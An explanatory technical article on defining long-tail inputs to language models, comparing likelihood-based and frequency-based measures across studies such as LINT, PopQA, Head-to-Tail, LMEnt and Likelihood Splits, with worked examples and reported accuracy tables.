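# Long-tail inputs for language models: definitions by likelihood and by frequency

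## Heads, tails and the probability a language model gives a text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text and, by combining those probabilities, to whole texts. Researchers call the rare inputs to such a model "long-tail" inputs, after the long, thin end of a frequency chart. They test models on them because a model that handles common text well may do worse on uncommon text, but they do not all measure rarity in the same way. Two statements from LINT, a dataset of simple inferences introduced in *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023), show the difficulty:

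- If Organization X has a branch in the Great Lakes Region, it has an office in North America.
- If Organization X has a branch in the Tarapaca Region, it has an office in South America.

LINT lists the Great Lakes statement under "head" and the statement about Tarapaca, a region in northern Chile, under "long-tail". The two have the same grammar, and both go from a region to its continent. The Tarapaca statement could be rarer in the sense that English texts mention Tarapaca less often than the Great Lakes, or in the sense that a language model gives the whole statement a lower probability. LINT sorted its statements by this probability. Measuring it requires a model, whereas mentions can be counted directly in a collection of texts, and the two results need not agree.

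### Tokens, log-likelihood and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain that a fixed list of whole words would always miss some, because longer texts keep adding new ones. Shakespeare's works are 884,000 words long and contain about 31,000 distinct words. Google's collection of a trillion words contains 13 million distinct words that occur at least 40 times. A model whose vocabulary includes pieces of words can spell out a new word, letter by letter if necessary.

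A model scores a text one token at a time, each time conditioning on the tokens so far. The chain rule of probability turns these steps into a probability for the whole text. For three tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose a model splits "Bananas are yellow" into three tokens and assigns these invented probabilities: 0.01 to "Bananas" as the first token, 0.5 to "are" after "Bananas", and 0.2 to "yellow" after "Bananas are". The text then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001.

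Such products shrink quickly, and for a page of text they become too small for a computer to store, so software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. With natural logarithms, the example becomes −4.61 − 0.69 − 1.61 = −6.91. This sum is the log-likelihood of the text. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. If the last word is "purple", with a probability of 0.002, the sum drops by 4.6 to −11.51, which means the text is 100 times less probable.

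Log-likelihoods are harder to compare when texts differ in length. Adding a full stop with a probability of 0.5 to "Bananas are yellow" lowers the log-likelihood to −7.60, although the text is no stranger than before. Perplexity corrects for length. For a text of N tokens, it is the Nth root of one divided by the text's probability, and it can be read as the number of equally likely options at an average step.

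| Text | Probability | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas are yellow | 0.001 | −6.91 | 10.0 |
| Bananas are yellow. | 0.0005 | −7.60 | 6.7 |
| Bananas are purple | 0.00001 | −11.51 | 46.4 |

The full stop lowers both the probability of the text and its perplexity. Sorting by log-likelihood therefore moves the punctuated sentence towards the tail, while sorting by perplexity moves it towards the head.

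Both scores depend on the model as much as on the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, trained three simple models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and scored the same 1.5 million words of test text with each. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the preceding word had 170, and the one that used the two preceding words had 109. They add that perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. A researcher can therefore rank texts under one stated model, but no log-likelihood cutoff defines which texts are rare in general.

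### Zipf-like distributions, corpora and knowledge bases

When the distinct words in a long text are ranked from most to least frequent, the few very frequent words form the head and the many infrequent ones form the tail. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* describes the pattern that George Kingsley Zipf found in the 1920s, in which the second word occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on.

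Each word in the tail is rare, but together they make up a lot of text. If a vocabulary of one million words followed Zipf's rule exactly, the 1,000 most frequent words would account for about 52% of running text and the other 999,000 for about 48%. Real texts follow the rule only roughly, and the counts of very infrequent words fall off more steeply than it predicts. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 English texts from Project Gutenberg, and the most successful version fitted a little over 40% of them. "Zipf-like" is therefore the safer term. It describes a distribution with a few very high counts, a long run of low ones, and no natural point where the head stops, so whoever builds a test has to choose the cutoff.

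Facts and names show a similar pattern. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the facts in web-scale text as roughly Zipfian too, with a small fraction occurring very often and most occurring rarely. Researchers count entities (the particular people, places, organisations and things that a text names) mainly in pretraining corpora or knowledge bases. A pretraining corpus is the text on which developers first train a language model to predict the next token. A knowledge base is a database, such as Wikidata, that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example "Tarapaca, country, Chile". An entity is rare in a corpus if few documents mention it, and rare in a knowledge base if few stored facts involve it.

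### Three distributions that have a tail

Whether an input is "in the tail" depends on the distribution. This could be text in use (whatever people write, say and type into a system), the corpus that developers trained a particular model on, or the model's own distribution (the probabilities it assigns to texts).

People usually care about text in use, but nobody can measure it directly. A corpus is a finite sample of it, shaped by whoever collected it. Jurafsky and Martin give a small example from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a set of 9,332 sentences that people put to a dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. After "want", "Chinese" has a relative frequency of 0.0065 and "English" 0.0011. A model built from these pair counts gives "I want Chinese food" about six times the probability of "I want English food". The ratio comes from what people in Berkeley wanted to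 eat, not from English grammar, and a corpus from another city could well reverse it.

In that toy model, the probabilities are rescaled counts. A modern model's distribution also comes from its corpus, but training only pushes the probabilities towards the patterns in the text. The model also gives probability to sentences that the corpus lacks, and its probabilities can be systematically wrong. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) found that models gave rare sequences too little probability.

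Researchers cannot observe the distribution of text in use, so they substitute one of the other two distributions for it. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, state openly that they approximate an utterance's likelihood in the real distribution by its likelihood under a language model. Using a corpus count to measure how common something is in the world is also a substitution. But if the question is how often the training text mentioned Tarapaca, a count from that text measures this directly.

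### Why nobody can rank sentences by counting them

Even if counts can define a tail of words or names, they can't define a tail of whole sentences, because nearly every count is zero. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small to give good counts for entire sentences, since people keep producing new ones.

Zero counts appear even for two-word sequences. For the Berkeley corpus, they tabulate how often each of eight words follows each of the others or itself. Although they chose words that go together, such as "want", "eat", "Chinese" and "food", 32 of the 64 cells contain a zero. Zeros are far more common for longer sequences. Shakespeare's vocabulary, about 29,000 words by their count in this chapter, allows some 844 million pairs and about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, but his complete works contain fewer than 900,000 words.

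LeBrun and colleagues describe this as a distribution with a "large number of rare events". This means that after any number of draws anyone could make in practice, the probability that the next item will be one that has not come up before is still above zero. A standard estimate of that probability, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of items that have occurred exactly once divided by the total number of draws. If 600 of 1,000 sampled phrases occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next phrase is new is 60%. LeBrun and colleagues applied the estimate to part of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that researchers often use for training. For sequences of three or more words, the chance of drawing a new one was still substantial after ten million draws.

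Most sentences in the language therefore have a count of zero, though some are far more probable than others. LeBrun and colleagues give one sentence reporting that a pond in Parc Lafontaine was full to the brim with Diet Coke, and another that reads "Certain nak indicate liberationing among theorter codity voters vandalized." Probably neither had occurred before, so a sentence count cannot separate them, but almost any reader of English would call the Diet Coke sentence far more probable. A count probably cannot separate LINT's two statements either, because their stilted template wording makes it doubtful that any corpus contained them.

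Some researchers avoid the problem by counting parts of a text. "Tarapaca" has a usable count even if the sentence around it does not, and so do ordinary words and many individual facts. But the count ignores everything else in the sentence, so a simple question and a complicated one about the same region are treated as equally rare.

Other researchers use a model's likelihood, which exists for every sentence. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, takes the exponential of each score, and divides each result by their total. Exponentials are always positive, so no token or sentence gets a probability of exactly zero. By contrast, if a training text contains "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers", a model built from raw counts of word pairs gives any sentence with that phrase a probability of zero, unless the builder shifts some probability from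 observed pairs to unobserved ones. The drawback of a likelihood is that it depends on the whole sentence, so a low value alone does not show which part was unusual.

### Generalisation tests and the two definitions

Researchers sort inputs into head and tail to run a generalisation test. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, describes such a test as measuring how well a model performs on a test set, given how that set relates to the data the model learned from. For decades, the two sets only had to be different. Researchers shuffled a dataset and held part of it back for testing, so the test examples closely resembled the training examples. Models came to score at or above human level on many such tests, then failed on inputs that differed in genre, structure or even just the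 wording of the task.

In newer tests, the designers state in advance how the test data differ from the training data. The test sentences may be longer, for example, or come from another field. In a long-tail test, the inputs are rarer, but the rule that links an input to its right answer stays the same. The difference is hard to state when a model was trained on trillions of tokens, because the designers need some idea of what those tokens contained.

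Researchers also choose which ability a model should carry over to rare cases. Godbole and Jia write that they test whether models can process long-tail sentences, not whether models have memorised long-tail knowledge. A model could parse the Tarapaca statement correctly and still get the answer wrong because it had never learned which continent Tarapaca is on.

In their survey, Badhe and colleagues find no single agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, though researchers commonly measure its rarity by the frequency of tokens, entities or documents. For inputs in general, most experiments use one of two definitions. Under the frequency-based definition, an input is in the tail if the entities, facts or words in it occur rarely in a chosen source, such as a pretraining corpus or a knowledge base. Godbole and Jia introduced the likelihood-based definition, under which an input is in the tail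 if a language model gives it a lower likelihood than comparable inputs. *In Search of the Long-Tail* adopts this definition and takes comparable inputs to be statements of similar length and format. The Tarapaca statement is in the tail under the frequency-based definition because of one name, so it would stay there however anyone reworded the rest. It is also in the tail under the likelihood-based definition because the whole statement scores below others built on the same template, but a different model or wording could change that.

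## Defining the tail by counting entities and facts

A researcher who defines rare inputs by count has to choose what to count, where to count it, and how low the count must be. Three research groups made these choices differently in 2022 and 2023. All three tested models on closed-book question answering, in which the model answers short factual questions without any text to consult. The question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", whose answer is Florence, can illustrate all three methods.

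### Documents that mention both the question and the answer

The Dante question comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They count documents in a pretraining corpus in four steps.

1. Software called an entity linker goes through every document, finds the names, and attaches each to an entry in a knowledge base. "Dante" and "Alighieri" should end up at the same entry, and "Florence" at the Italian city, not at a person called Florence.
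2. For every entity, the researchers store a list of the documents that mention it.
3. They run the linker on the question and its accepted answers. The most common entity among the answers becomes the answer entity. The question entity is whichever entity in the question shares the most documents with it.
4. They count the documents that are on both lists. This is the relevant document count.

If Dante appeared in documents 3, 348, 810 and 1,032 of a tiny corpus, and Florence in 3, 348 and 910, the count would be 2, because both appear in documents 3 and 348. The real corpora totaled 2.1 terabytes of text, and linking the entities in them took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. Kandpal and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that a text that mentions both the subject and the object of a stored fact often states the fact too.

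"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" mainly groups questions by their number of relevant training documents, in bins that grow by a factor of ten (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), without setting a single cutoff for the tail. A separate analysis treats fewer than 100 documents as rare. The largest model tested was BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On TriviaQA, a standard collection of factual questions, BLOOM's accuracy rose from 25% at about 10 relevant documents to above 55% at about 10,000.

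Kandpal and colleagues also tried the simpler method of counting documents for just one of the two entities. Across all questions, accuracy rose with either entity's count, but the correlation disappeared among questions with fewer than five joint documents. A count for Dante alone therefore predicts accuracy mainly because common entities tend to share documents with many other entities.

Rare questions might also be harder, so the researchers checked how well human annotators did on a second collection, Natural Questions, with the background text in front of them. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas the models did worst on such questions.

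### Page views of the subject

Linking the entities in a whole corpus takes a lot of computation, and outsiders cannot do it if the developer keeps the corpus private. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a measure that is easier to obtain, the number of monthly views of the Wikipedia article about a question's subject.

Their dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions. The researchers drew facts at random from Wikidata for 16 types of relation, such as place of birth, director and capital, and put each subject into a handwritten template. The fact "Dante Alighieri, place of birth, Florence" would become "In what city was Dante Alighieri born?", and its popularity would be the monthly views of Dante's Wikipedia article. The dataset's Hugging Face page also lists views for the object, which is Florence in this example. The main analysis uses only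 the subject's views because Mallen and colleagues wanted to predict from the question alone whether a model would know the answer, and a system can't look up the object's popularity until it has worked out the answer.

PopQA has no official boundary between head and tail either. Mallen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the logarithm of page views and gave separate figures for the 4,000 least popular questions. The largest version of GPT-Neo, an open model with 20 billion parameters, answered 16% of those correctly. A 6-billion-parameter model from the same family scored at most one point lower. OpenAI's GPT-3 (davinci-003) reached 19%, compared with about 35% on the whole dataset.

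The strength of the link between popularity and accuracy varied by relation. For questions about a subject's country, accuracy was high and showed no trend with page views, probably because a name often suggests the country. A model can answer such a question about an entity it has barely encountered, so low popularity alone doesn't make a fact hard.

### Thirds of the total popularity

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) set a boundary for the tail in *Head-to-Tail*, a benchmark of 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general knowledge. The measure of popularity depends on the source. A film's popularity is its number of votes on IMDb, a book's is its number of ratings on Goodreads, and an article's is its number of citations. The general-knowledge questions come from DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia, where an entity's popularity is the number of stored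 facts that contain it.

The researchers rank the entities of each type by popularity and add up their scores, starting with the most popular. The entities that make up the first third of the total are the head, those in the second third are the torso, and the rest are the tail. In their toy example, twelve entities have scores of 8, 4, 2, 2 and eight 1s, which add up to 24, so each group accounts for 8. The head is the one entity with a score of 8, the torso is the next three, and the tail is the eight entities with a score of 1.

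On real data, this rule puts most entities in the tail. Of about 7.5 million IMDb titles, 767 are in the head and 4,113 in the torso. The title ranked 5,000th by votes is therefore in the tail, though few film fans would call it obscure. DBpedia is less lopsided, with 1.3% of entities in the head, 15.8% in the torso and 82.9% in the tail. The Dante question would count as a general one, and Dante very likely has enough stored facts to be among the roughly 104,000 entities in DBpedia's head.

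Sun and colleagues wrote equal numbers of questions for the three groups and told the models to reply "unsure" if they did not know. The results for two models of 2023, as percentages of all questions, were:

| Model | Answer | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | correct | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4 | wrong | 23.3 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | correct | 16.2 | 13.2 | 6.1 |
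| Llama 2 (70B) | wrong | 30.3 | 33.0 | 38.6 |

GPT-4's accuracy halved from head to tail, but so did the share of questions it attempted. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy fell only from about 63% to 54%. Llama 2 attempted nearly as many tail questions as head questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted fell from about 35% to 14%. Closed-book accuracy therefore also depends on how often a model declines to answer, which developers can change without changing the facts it has stored.

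Relations can be rare as well. DBpedia contains many more facts about places of birth, for instance, than about external auditors. Sun and colleagues sorted the general questions again, this time by the number of stored facts that use each relation, and found no consistent correlation between a relation's popularity and the models' accuracy. The 522 questions about head and torso relations were barely easier than the 8,610 about tail relations. Of the 16 models, 13 did slightly better on the more popular relations, but the largest gap was 6 points (GPT-4, with 42.9% against 36.8%). Sorting the same questions by entity gave GPT-4 a gap of 20 points between head and tail. Sun and colleagues suggest that rare relations are not much harder because their names usually make their meaning plain and the facts stored under them are often about popular entities.

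### A common entity with a rare fact

Of the three methods, only the relevant document count can show that a fact about a famous person is rare. If the question were who Dante's mother was, PopQA's page views and Head-to-Tail's number of stored facts would stay the same, because both describe Dante rather than the particular fact. The relevant document count would be much lower, since far fewer documents name his mother, Bella, than name Florence.

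Counting relevant documents can't separate every pair of facts. Florence is both where Dante was born and the city that banished him, so questions about his birth and his exile would have the same relevant documents. But an article on the exile may never mention where he was born. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues read one randomly chosen relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained part of what was needed. A count of 10 may therefore mean that only three or four documents state the fact.

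Linking errors also affect the far end of the tail. The researchers discarded any question with no relevant documents as a probable linking mistake. Many probably were mistakes, but the rule also removes questions about facts that the corpus really lacked.

Ambiguous names cause more trouble if a researcher searches for strings instead of using the linker. One Head-to-Tail question is who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 answered Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. A string search would count mentions of both books together and make the Woods novel look much more common than it is.

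Page views have a different weakness, which is that they measure readers' interest. A new television series can multiply an article's views without changing a corpus collected the year before. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure changes over time and may not match how often people discuss an entity on the web.

When a training corpus is closed, researchers also have to estimate its document counts. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so Kandpal and colleagues scaled up the counts from OpenWebText and put the results in an appendix with a warning. When they ranked the TriviaQA questions by relevant document count in each of five public corpora, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). This agreement makes it reasonable to guess which facts are rarer than others in a private corpus, but not how many documents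 mention any one of them.

Counting entities misses some kinds of rare input. Badhe and colleagues call low frequency "necessary but insufficient" for long-tail knowledge and sort it into four overlapping kinds: linguistic, cultural, domain-specific and temporal. The linguistic category includes reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English, which models often fail although they reliably solve the same problems in standard English. Both versions contain the same entities, and only the dialect is rarer. The temporal category includes events from after a model's training, which have a count of zero in its corpus however widely people discuss them.

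### Counting mentions in text a model actually read

The most reliable way to get good counts is to prepare the corpus before training models on it. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) did this with English Wikipedia. They split its 3.6 billion tokens into 10.5 million passages and marked which entities each passage mentions. They then trained twelve models of up to a billion parameters and recorded which passages each model processed at each training step.

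Their marks come from three sources. Wikipedia's own hyperlinks are the most reliable, but editors usually link only the first mention in an article. An entity linker adds further names, and coreference resolution identifies what expressions such as "the team" or "his" refer to. In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, "Buffalo" can mean the Buffalo Bills in one sentence and the city in another, and "the team" means the Bills.

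Gottesman and colleagues compared their index with string search on 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether the passages mentioned the right entity. As they retrieved more passages per entity, precision stayed above 97% for the index. It fell to 84% for a search on full names, and to 27% for one that also accepted nicknames and ignored capitalization. Adding alternative names to a search is a common way to find more mentions, but here the false matches it added outweighed the correct ones.

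The researchers also tested which count best predicts their one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA questions. They compared five: the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer, only the subject, or only the answer, and the page views of the subject and of the answer. The count of passages mentioning both followed accuracy most closely, including for models that other developers had trained on more than Wikipedia. This is good evidence for Kandpal and colleagues' choice to count pairs of entities rather than single entities. But the LMEnt models are small and weak by current standards. The one-billion-parameter model answered only 7.4% of PopQA correctly, but 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often occur together.

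### How repetition leads to a stored fact

Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model to test whether repetition causes a model to learn a fact, which a correlation between counts and accuracy does not show. They first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had, drew 100 from each group, and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus. Finally, they trained a second model on the rest.

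The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, the two models performed similarly, because the first model had hardly known the answers either. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model's knowledge of common facts depends on the relevant documents. It does not directly show how many extra documents a model would need to learn a rare fact.

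The effect is unsurprising given how models learn. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token in the text more probable. Thousands of sentences about Dante's birth in Florence adjust them in a similar direction, and because the wording varies, the model can connect Dante with Florence even in a phrasing it has not seen. A fact that occurs twice produces only two such adjustments, with millions for other text in between. Badhe and colleagues describe how the adjustments for other text can overwrite what the model learned from the rare fact. They add that a model can often reduce its error on a rare fact by learning a safe generic guess, for example that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.

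Models can still forget facts that appear often in their training data. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model on PopQA every 20,000 training steps and matched each change to the facts in the text it had just trained on. The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. Wording also seemed to matter. Among the most frequent facts, the training text used explicit names somewhat more often, and pronouns and descriptions less often, for those the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong.

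If uneven repetition is the problem, training on an even list of facts might solve it. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) further trained existing models on 46 million facts from Wikidata, keeping one object for each subject-relation pair. They also trained more often on facts that were hard for a model to learn. They counted how often each entity occurred in this set and defined the tail as the 15% of entities with the fewest occurrences and the popular group as the top 5%. More than 4 million of the 10.5 million entities occurred only once or twice, so the 15% cutoff divides a large group of entities with the same count.

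All the models still memorised facts about popular entities better. Training on each fact about Dante may help a model memorise the others, even if no single fact occurs more than once. Or the models may already have learned many of the popular facts in their original training. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a cleaner and more even source was not enough to remove the gap.

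### Retrieval as a remedy

In retrieval, a system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. Kandpal and colleagues first tested an ideal case by giving GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts. This reversed the usual pattern, and the models now did better on questions with fewer relevant documents, as the human annotators had. Evidently the models could understand the rare questions and find the answers in a passage, and had failed earlier because they didn't know the facts.

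When the researchers gave the models the top three paragraphs from a real search engine instead of the ideal passage, the gain was smaller but still largest for rare facts. The search used BM25, a standard method that ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the question. BM25 was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for rare facts, so retrieval weakens the dependence on document counts but does not remove it.

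Retrieval can also make answers worse. Mallen and colleagues found that giving davinci-003 the top-ranked paragraph from a search system called Contriever raised its accuracy on PopQA by a net 7 points. The paragraph turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of the questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. It contained the answer in 88% of the cases that improved, but in only 14% of those that got worse.

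Searching did the most harm on questions about popular entities, because the model could often answer correctly without it and a poor paragraph led it to a wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore set a popularity threshold for each type of relation and searched only below it. Their best combination reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. The threshold gives the tail a practical boundary, below which searching works better than relying on the model's memory. This boundary depends on the model, and the smaller models almost always did better with a search.

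Neither group expected larger models, the obvious alternative in 2022, to be enough. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for the BLOOM models and estimated that matching human accuracy on rare facts would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM has. (Their introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵.) Both groups extrapolated from models of that time and measured only whether answers were correct.

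### Missing facts and facts out of reach

A model that gives a wrong answer in a closed-book test may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it. Badhe and colleagues list several reasons a model may fail to produce a fact it has stored. Later training that rewards cautious answers may teach the model to decline obscure questions. Sampling, which picks each output token, often discards the least probable candidates first, and the correct name may be among them when the fact is rare.

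In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two failures apart in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested the models on each one in two ways.

- To see whether a model had stored a fact (they say "encoded"), they gave it the original passage, typically about 100 words, up to the point where the answer comes, and had it complete the sentence. In a variant, they replaced the last sentence with a direct question. If most of the model's eight responses to either prompt were correct, the fact counted as stored.
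- To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two went from the subject to the object and two from the object back to the subject, in different wordings. The model had to get most of its responses right on all four.

By this measure, the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Rarity mostly affected recall. The strongest models' storage rates differed by only a few percentage points between facts from popular pages and facts from rarely visited ones, while their recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. When Calderon and colleagues let models reason first, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

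If this holds more widely, the accuracies from 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to what recent models have stored. Part of the gap between stored and recalled facts comes from the definitions, though, because a fact counts as stored if a model succeeds on one of two heavily prompted tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four bare questions. These definitions can't easily explain why the gap is so much wider for unpopular facts, since they apply equally to popular ones. A bigger limitation is that the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training text. A page with few visitors may therefore still have been in the corpus, perhaps in several copies. "Rare" here means rarely visited, and the study does not show that models have stored facts from the obscure parts of the web.

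Storage can also be partial. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, derive a limit on how well any learner can answer from a memory of fixed size. Suppose there are N possible questions, each with one of K equally likely answers that follow no pattern. The learner sees the answers to M of them and has B bits in which to store what it saw. Its average error is then at least

(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

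The first term covers questions whose answers the learner has seen, and the second covers the rest, where it can only guess. B/M is the number of bits available per fact, and δ is the lowest error rate any code can achieve with that many bits. With ten possible answers, perfect storage takes about 3.3 bits per fact, so 160 bits hold 48 facts. If the learner has to fit 96 facts into the same 160 bits, the formula gives an error rate of at least 26% on facts it has seen.

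Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models by training them on made-up pairs of names and labels while limiting how many parameters could change. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, errors on facts from the training set increased with the number of facts. When more parameters could change, the model could learn more facts before errors increased. Their formula treats all facts as equally frequent, so it does not by itself predict more errors on rare facts. It does show that a model can be trained on a fact without storing it accurately.

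This complicates the distinction that Calderon and colleagues draw. A model with only an imprecise record of a fact might complete the sentence correctly after 100 words of helpful context but fail on a bare question, and their test would classify that as a failure of recall. A correct answer after reasoning doesn't settle whether the model had stored the fact either, because a model can sometimes infer a fact from others it has stored. Retrieval can help in either case, since it puts the answer in the prompt.

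## Defining the tail by likelihood and splitting a dataset with it

Counting entities or facts identifies questions that a model may lack the knowledge to answer. Godbole and Jia instead wanted to identify inputs that a model may fail to process because the sentence itself is unusual. Their method, Likelihood Splits, re-splits an existing dataset so that examples with a high likelihood under a language model form the training set and those with a low likelihood form the test set. It needs no new examples or human labels.

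A random split gives both parts of a dataset about the same mix of common and rare inputs. A Likelihood Split instead tests whether a model that learned a task from common sentences can still do it on rare ones.

Godbole and Jia applied the method to three English datasets:

- SPIDER has 8,034 questions about databases, such as how many singers a table lists. The model has to translate each question into a program in SQL, the standard language for querying databases.
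- SNLI has about 569,000 pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).
- BoolQ has 12,697 yes/no questions, each with a passage to consult.

### From scores to a split

The basic procedure has three steps.

1. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives every input x a score s(x), which is the log-likelihood of its tokens.
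2. The researchers choose a fraction p and put that share of the examples, those with the lowest scores, into an evaluation set. All the others form the training set.
3. They divide the evaluation set at random into a development set and a test set. The development set serves to pick the best version of a model during training, and the test set gives the final result.

Both smaller sets come from the tail. If the development set came from the head, the researchers would pick the version that fitted the head best and would underestimate what the model could do on the tail.

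The fraction p depends on how large an evaluation set the researchers want. Going by the sizes they report, the tail was about the least likely 26% of SPIDER, 40% of BoolQ and 3.5% of SNLI.

GPT-2 learned from general web text, where database questions are unusual. Godbole and Jia tried two ways of adapting it. With prompting, they put a short instruction such as "write a database question:" before each question and scored only the question. With fine-tuning, they trained GPT-2 further on the dataset, so the scores reflected more of what is common or rare in the dataset, and less of what is common or rare on the web, than before.

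Fine-tuning a model raises the likelihoods it gives to its training texts, so the researchers divided the dataset at random into three parts, called folds. For each fold, they trained a copy of GPT-2 on the other two and used it to score that fold. The number of folds was arbitrary and made a modest difference. With five folds, 80% of SPIDER's evaluation examples stayed the same, as did 89% of BoolQ's and 92% of SNLI's, and the accuracies they compared changed by at most about two points.

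SNLI and BoolQ need another adjustment because each input has two parts. The hypothesis "The man is asleep" is an ordinary sentence, but it is surprising after the premise "A man is juggling torches." Godbole and Jia therefore scored the second part given the first:

s(x) = log P(x₂ | x₁)

Here x₁ is the premise or passage, and x₂ is the hypothesis or question. For SNLI, they also included the correct label in GPT-2's prompt, so that GPT-2 scores a contradiction as a contradiction rather than as a failed continuation of the premise. They then split each label's examples separately and combined the results. Without this step, one label might dominate the tail, and a change in accuracy could come from the mix of labels.

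For SPIDER, the researchers also required every atom in the evaluation set to occur at least once in training. An atom is the smallest unit of a program, such as a function name. After sorting the examples by likelihood, they swapped some between the two sets until the requirement was met. A test that required an SQL function the model had never seen would not be a fair test of generalisation. As a result of the swaps, some questions with very low likelihood end up in the training set.

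### Length control, with six questions

Because log-likelihood falls with length, a plain Likelihood Split based on GPT-2's scores moves long examples into the test set. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) reports the same negative correlation between log-likelihood and length for HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending for a text. A correlation with length remained even after dividing each score by the number of bytes in the text. Godbole and Jia considered perplexity, but it overcorrected for length and filled the evaluation set with short examples.

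To compare texts of similar length, they sorted the examples into buckets by word count and took the lowest-scoring fraction p from each bucket. The six questions below show the effect when p is one third. The questions, scores and buckets are invented.

| | Question | Words | Score | Plain split | Length-controlled split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | How many singers are there? | 5 | −15 | train | train |
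| B | What is the average age? | 5 | −17 | train | train |
| C | Which herpetologists own heated terrariums? | 5 | −44 | train | test |
| D | What are the names of all students who are older than 20? | 12 | −38 | train | train |
| E | What are the names of singers who have more than two albums? | 12 | −47 | test | train |
| F | Which stadiums hosted no concert in the year with the most concerts? | 12 | −55 | test | test |

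The plain split puts E and F in the tail because they have the two lowest scores overall. Both are long, and E is a routine question. The length-controlled split takes the lowest-scoring input from each bucket, so F stays in the tail and C replaces E. C has a higher score than E but is far less likely than the other five-word questions.

The rule about atoms could still change the result. If F were the only question whose program needed a particular SQL function, F would have to go into training and another question would take its place.

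### Accuracy on the three datasets

The tested models date from 2019 and 2020 and have well under a billion parameters. Godbole and Jia trained each model on one part of a split and tested it on the rest. The table gives the accuracies in per cent for the splits made with a fine-tuned GPT-2.

| Dataset | Tested model | Random split | Likelihood Split | With length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER | T5-base | 78.6 | 66.0 | 71.3 |
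| SNLI | ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa-large | 84.4 | 79.3 | 78.9 |

Godbole and Jia express the drops as relative increases in error. On SPIDER, T5-base got 21.4% of the questions wrong with a random split and 34.0% with a Likelihood Split, an increase of 59%. The increases were 93% on SNLI and 33% on BoolQ. With length control, the increases calculated from the table are 34% on SPIDER, 104% on SNLI and 35% on BoolQ.

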